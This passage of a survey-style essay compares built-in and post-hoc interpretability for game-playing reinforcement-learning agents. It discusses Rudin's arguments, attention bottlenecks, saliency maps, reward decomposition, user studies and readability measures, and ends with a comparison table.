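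The first step is a strong objection to imitations of a policy, and the problem is worse for agents because they act many times in a row. Suppose a decision tree agrees with a network on 90% of frames. If its mistakes were independent, it would predict ten consecutive actions correctly only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. Real mistakes probably cluster in certain situations, so the true figure could be higher or lower, but agreement on single frames is weak evidence of agreement over a whole manoeuvre.

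The step is weaker against explanations that are not meant to copy the model. The statement "This agent depends on the colour of the bricks" can be true even though it leaves out nearly everything about how the agent plays Breakout, and Beylier and colleagues tested it by changing the colour. Rudin would object that such statements leave out too much. She shows a picture of a husky whose saliency map looks almost the same whether it is meant to explain the label "Siberian husky" or the label "transverse flute". She argues that people can know where a network looks without knowing what it does with that part of the image.

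The objection is fair, but it applies equally to a picture of AttentionAgent's ten patches. Rudin also grants that post-hoc explanation can help find errors. She mentions a network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which describes the equipment and not the patient, and says that even a post-hoc explanation of the black box would have exposed this.

Her second step applies only to data made up of meaningful, named quantities, for which she claims simple and complex models usually perform alike. Pixels are not such quantities, and she acknowledges that deep learning brings large gains for images. There she proposes building some readability into the network instead. Her example is a prototype network, which classifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a typical clay-colored sparrow, and adding up the weighted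 similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were derived from, but harder to train.

The evidence from agents is mixed. AttentionAgent and the Sparse network of Nikulin and colleagues kept their scores while restricting or weighting the image. But small trees did badly in LunarLander even though they received named quantities, so good features are not always enough, at least for trees of that size.

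CarRacing seems to have a large Rashomon set. Tang and colleagues' agent drives by selecting road edges, Pinto's drives by selecting a patch of grass, and both solve the game. This supports Rudin's argument, because a designer can choose the policy that is easier to follow.

### Why both sides need measurements

In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) do not accept either side's claim that its explanations are faithful. They point out that designers of models with built-in interpretability usually constrain only part of the model. For example, a neural modular network answers a question by assembling a small program such as "find the numbers, filter them, take the largest". The program is readable, but each step is a separate network that may not do what its name suggests. AttentionAgent's controller is similarly unconstrained.

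Madsen and colleagues complain that researchers keep proposing post-hoc methods and then discrediting them. Different measures of which inputs matter often give conflicting results. Probes have found linguistic properties in untrained language networks about as well as in trained ones, which suggests that a probe can succeed without detecting anything the network learned. Madsen and colleagues conclude that both approaches have few successes to show. That seems too harsh for work on agents now, because the Sokoban studies succeeded, although they covered only one small network and a handful of variants.

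Madsen and colleagues also raise a practical objection to Rudin. Companies often lack the staff to develop a readable model for their own problem, so they choose between a basic decision tree and a ready-made network that performs better. Rudin accepts that many organisations lack such people, but replies that when a mistake is serious enough, an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model.

Madsen and colleagues describe three ways to go beyond the two approaches. One is to train a model so that a chosen explanation method becomes faithful to it. Jethani and colleagues' REAL-X, designed to avoid encoding, is an example. Another is to have a model explain itself in words, as chatbots do. Madsen and colleagues consider this risky because people train models to give explanations that look right without knowing how the models reached their answers.

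The remaining proposal is to design models so that the faithfulness of their explanations is easy to measure. The usual test removes the inputs that an explanation marks as important and records how much the output changes. Partly hidden inputs can distort the result if they are unfamiliar to the model, so the model is trained on them from the start. The test is then fair, and researchers can even search for the explanation that scores best on it. They have done this with language models without changing the architecture.

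Nobody appears to have tried it on a game-playing agent, though it would address a weakness in Huber and colleagues' tests of saliency maps, where the result depended on whether they covered the screen with black or with noise. Islam and Huber already train TaskSense on randomly darkened views of the screen to help it learn, and this might also make removal tests of the agent fairer.

### Built-in and post-hoc explanation on the same task

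Few studies compare the two approaches directly. *Intrinsic interpretability at parity* (Braakman, Mohammadi Ziabari and colleagues, 2026) does so for a system that predicts whether students will complete an online course. For each student, the system receives facts such as age, test results and clicks on course pages. A policy trained by reinforcement learning selects some of these facts, and a second network makes the prediction from that selection.

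The original policy needs a separate method to explain its selection, such as SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributes by trying many combinations of them. Braakman and colleagues replaced this policy with two attention-based policies whose weights directly show what each policy favours. Accuracy stayed the same, with an F1 score of 0.92 on a summarised version of the data and 0.80 on the full version. Producing an explanation became up to about 100 times faster.

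Reading off attention weights is bound to be faster than running a second method many times, but that doesn't make the weights faithful explanations. Fatehi, Ghourtani and Sonee (2026), in *Interpretable Attention-Based Multi-Agent PPO for Latency Spike Resolution in 6G RAN Slicing*, describe the attention in their agents for managing mobile networks as "zero-cost, faithful explanations". The weights do require almost no extra computation, but checking whether they are faithful requires tests of the kind that Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed.

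A follow-up to the student study shows how a selection can mislead. Hinkenhuis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Integrating Fairness and Explainability in a Multiple Instance Reinforcement Learning System*, went back to the older policy because Braakman and colleagues had found its selections the sparsest. The policy selected the student's age group in 99% of cases and gender in 90%. A teacher seeing this would probably conclude that both matter a great deal, but Hinkenhuis and colleagues found no clear relationship between either one and passing the course.

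The size of the selection may explain this. The policy had to pass on 20 facts out of at most 39, so it had plenty of room for facts that added little to the prediction. In one variant of the system, gender appeared in only 57% of selections and age in 63%, yet the F1 score fell only from 0.923 to 0.921. The predictor evidently received both facts far more often than accurate prediction required.

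The closest published comparison for agents that play Atari games is the Pong study of SCoBots, in which a decision tree exposed a shortcut that saliency maps had not. The comparison was uncontrolled because the tree and the maps described different agents.

### What people learned from explanations

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested 124 students who had never taken a course in AI. The students watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects each turn. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted the agent's choice and then saw what it did. Along with the choice, one group saw saliency maps explaining it, one saw reward bars, one saw both, and the control group saw no explanation.

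Reward bars show what kinds of reward the agent expects. Its designers divided the score into six types, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones, and trained a separate network to predict each:

Q(s,a) = Σ_c Q_c(s,a)

Here Q_c(s,a) is the future reward of type c that the agent expects after taking action a in state s. The agent takes the action with the highest total across reward types. The bars are a built-in explanation because they show the numbers that determine this choice, although each number comes from an opaque network. The saliency maps were post-hoc explanations, which Anderson and colleagues made by altering one property of an object, such as its health or whether it was a friend, and measuring how much each prediction changed.

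At the end, the students described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions against four basic facts about the agent. Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). Across all four groups, students who saw bars scored higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The corresponding result for maps was weaker and missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.086).

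The bars also helped people find a flaw in the agent, which expected heavy penalties for hurting its friends even when it was attacking an enemy. Only eight students noticed this, and all eight had seen the bars. Anderson and colleagues credit the maps with helping students notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, because 10 of the 15 who noticed had seen maps. This evidence is weak, because if half the students saw maps, a split at least this favourable to the maps would occur by chance about one time in seven.

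Being able to describe an agent well did not clearly help students predict its next move. Their accuracy varied greatly from one decision to another, and no group showed signs of improving during the session. The introduction may not have helped, because it described a saliency map as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", which encourages students to read more into a map than it contains.

In other studies, saliency maps gave people little help. When Iyer and colleagues asked people to predict a Pacman agent's next move, their object saliency maps were no more helpful than plain screenshots. In a 2021 user study, separate from their benchmark of saliency methods, Huber and colleagues added maps to short summaries of an agent's play made by HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that picks out the moments when the choice of action matters most. According to *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), the maps did not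 make the summaries more helpful, and participants reached 37% of the maximum score on a test of what the agents were trying to do.

*GANterfactual-RL* used counterfactual pictures instead, which show how a frame would have to change for the agent to act differently. Participants reached 50% on the test. The two percentages come from different studies with different participants, so the gap is only suggestive. Participants were not satisfied with the counterfactual pictures even though the pictures helped them, which suggests that asking users whether they like an explanation is a poor way to find out whether it works.

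Studies also define understanding differently. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), participants had to rank the types of reward by how much the agent prioritised them. Researchers can mark these rankings right or wrong without having to interpret written answers. But a person could rank the rewards correctly and still not know what the agent will do next.

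None of these studies tested an agent with a selective-attention bottleneck. A simple way to test AttentionAgent would be to show half the participants plain frames and the other half frames with the selected patches marked, then ask both groups to predict the agent's next action. The test should include altered scenes, such as the track with a false second lane, because on an ordinary track most people could guess the steering from the bend alone.

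### Measuring readability without people

User studies are slow, so researchers also use measures that they can calculate. The simplest is the size of the model. To find short rule lists, Rudin minimises:

error + λ × size

Error is the share of training cases that the model gets wrong, and size is the number of rules or leaves. With λ = 0.01, the search adds a rule only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases. She justifies this with research suggesting that people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

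The number of steps in one decision may be a better guide to whether a person could simulate a policy. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves takes ten comparisons. AttentionAgent's controller takes about 2,350 multiplications per frame, after a selection based on 279,841 comparisons between patches. By this measure, AttentionAgent is much harder to simulate than a large tree, even though it has few parameters for a network. The count doesn't show whether the quantities mean anything to the reader, so it cannot replace a user study.

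Hinkenhuis and colleagues measured the selection itself. One measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if the policy selects every kind of fact equally often and approaches 1 if it nearly always selects the same few. Their systems scored between about 0.45 and 0.54. To measure consistency, they split the test students into two random halves and compared how the policy ranked the facts in each. The rankings were almost identical, with correlations above 0.99.

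Both measures would suit an attention bottleneck, but neither tests whether the selected inputs matter. A policy that selected the portrait at the bottom of the Doom screen in every frame would be perfectly consistent, but a viewer would learn nothing about how the agent dodges.

### When the costs arise

A readable design takes the most work before anyone uses it. Its designers have to decide what "readable" means for the task, supply suitable features and often solve a harder training problem. Finding the best short rule list is hard in theory, although the algorithm that produced the three rules for Broward County finished in under a minute. AttentionAgent needed no hand-made features, but its training took a lot of computation.

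With post-hoc explanation, most of the work comes later. A computer can easily produce a saliency map, but people need much longer to check what it means, because they have to design a change to the game and rerun the agent. Explaining the network's internal calculations takes the most work, even for a network as small as the Sokoban agent's.

One way to reduce that work is to train the network so that its connections are easier to trace. OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers (2025) are language models in which most of the weights are zero, so each unit has few connections. This sparsity makes the models somewhat less capable. The method falls between the two approaches, because researchers still have to work out afterwards what the remaining connections do.

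Rudin wants the people who sell black boxes to carry more of the burden of proof. Her stronger proposal would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would only require companies to report how well readable models do on the same task. This requirement would be easy to adopt for agents, and it would let people measure the trade-off between accuracy and readability in each case instead of relying on a general belief about it.

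The table compares the main approaches on the four questions about an agent and their drawbacks. "Hard selection" means selection before any image processing, as in AttentionAgent. The last column assumes that the tree or program itself chooses the actions.

| | Hard selection | Soft attention | Saliency map | Probes and edits | Tree or program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Where does the agent look?** | Exact for what reaches the controller, but other patches can affect the choice | Approximate, because features mix neighbouring areas | An estimate that varies with the method | Only where activations match places on the screen | Shows which features it uses, but not where they came from |
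| **What does it recognise there?** | Partly, from many samples | Partly | No | Yes, for facts that researchers think to look for | Yes, if the features are reliable |
| **How does it turn that into an action?** | No | No | No | Largely, in the best-studied case | Yes |
| **What would it do if the scene changed?** | Needs a test | Needs a test | Needs a test | Some correct predictions | Yes, once the new feature values are known |
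| **Faithfulness** | Certain that unselected content stays out; use of the selected positions needs testing | Disputed, and varies between models | Varies; some methods barely depend on the weights | Good where edits change behaviour as predicted | Exact for the rules, but not for how a network computes the features |
| **Performance cost** | None evident in two games | Little for coarse maps, sometimes more for sharp ones | None | None | Small in simple tasks, large in some harder ones |
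| **Labour** | Special training, then little per picture | A small change to the network | Little per map, much more to test its meaning | High, and grows with the network | High if people must supply features; large trees are slow to read |
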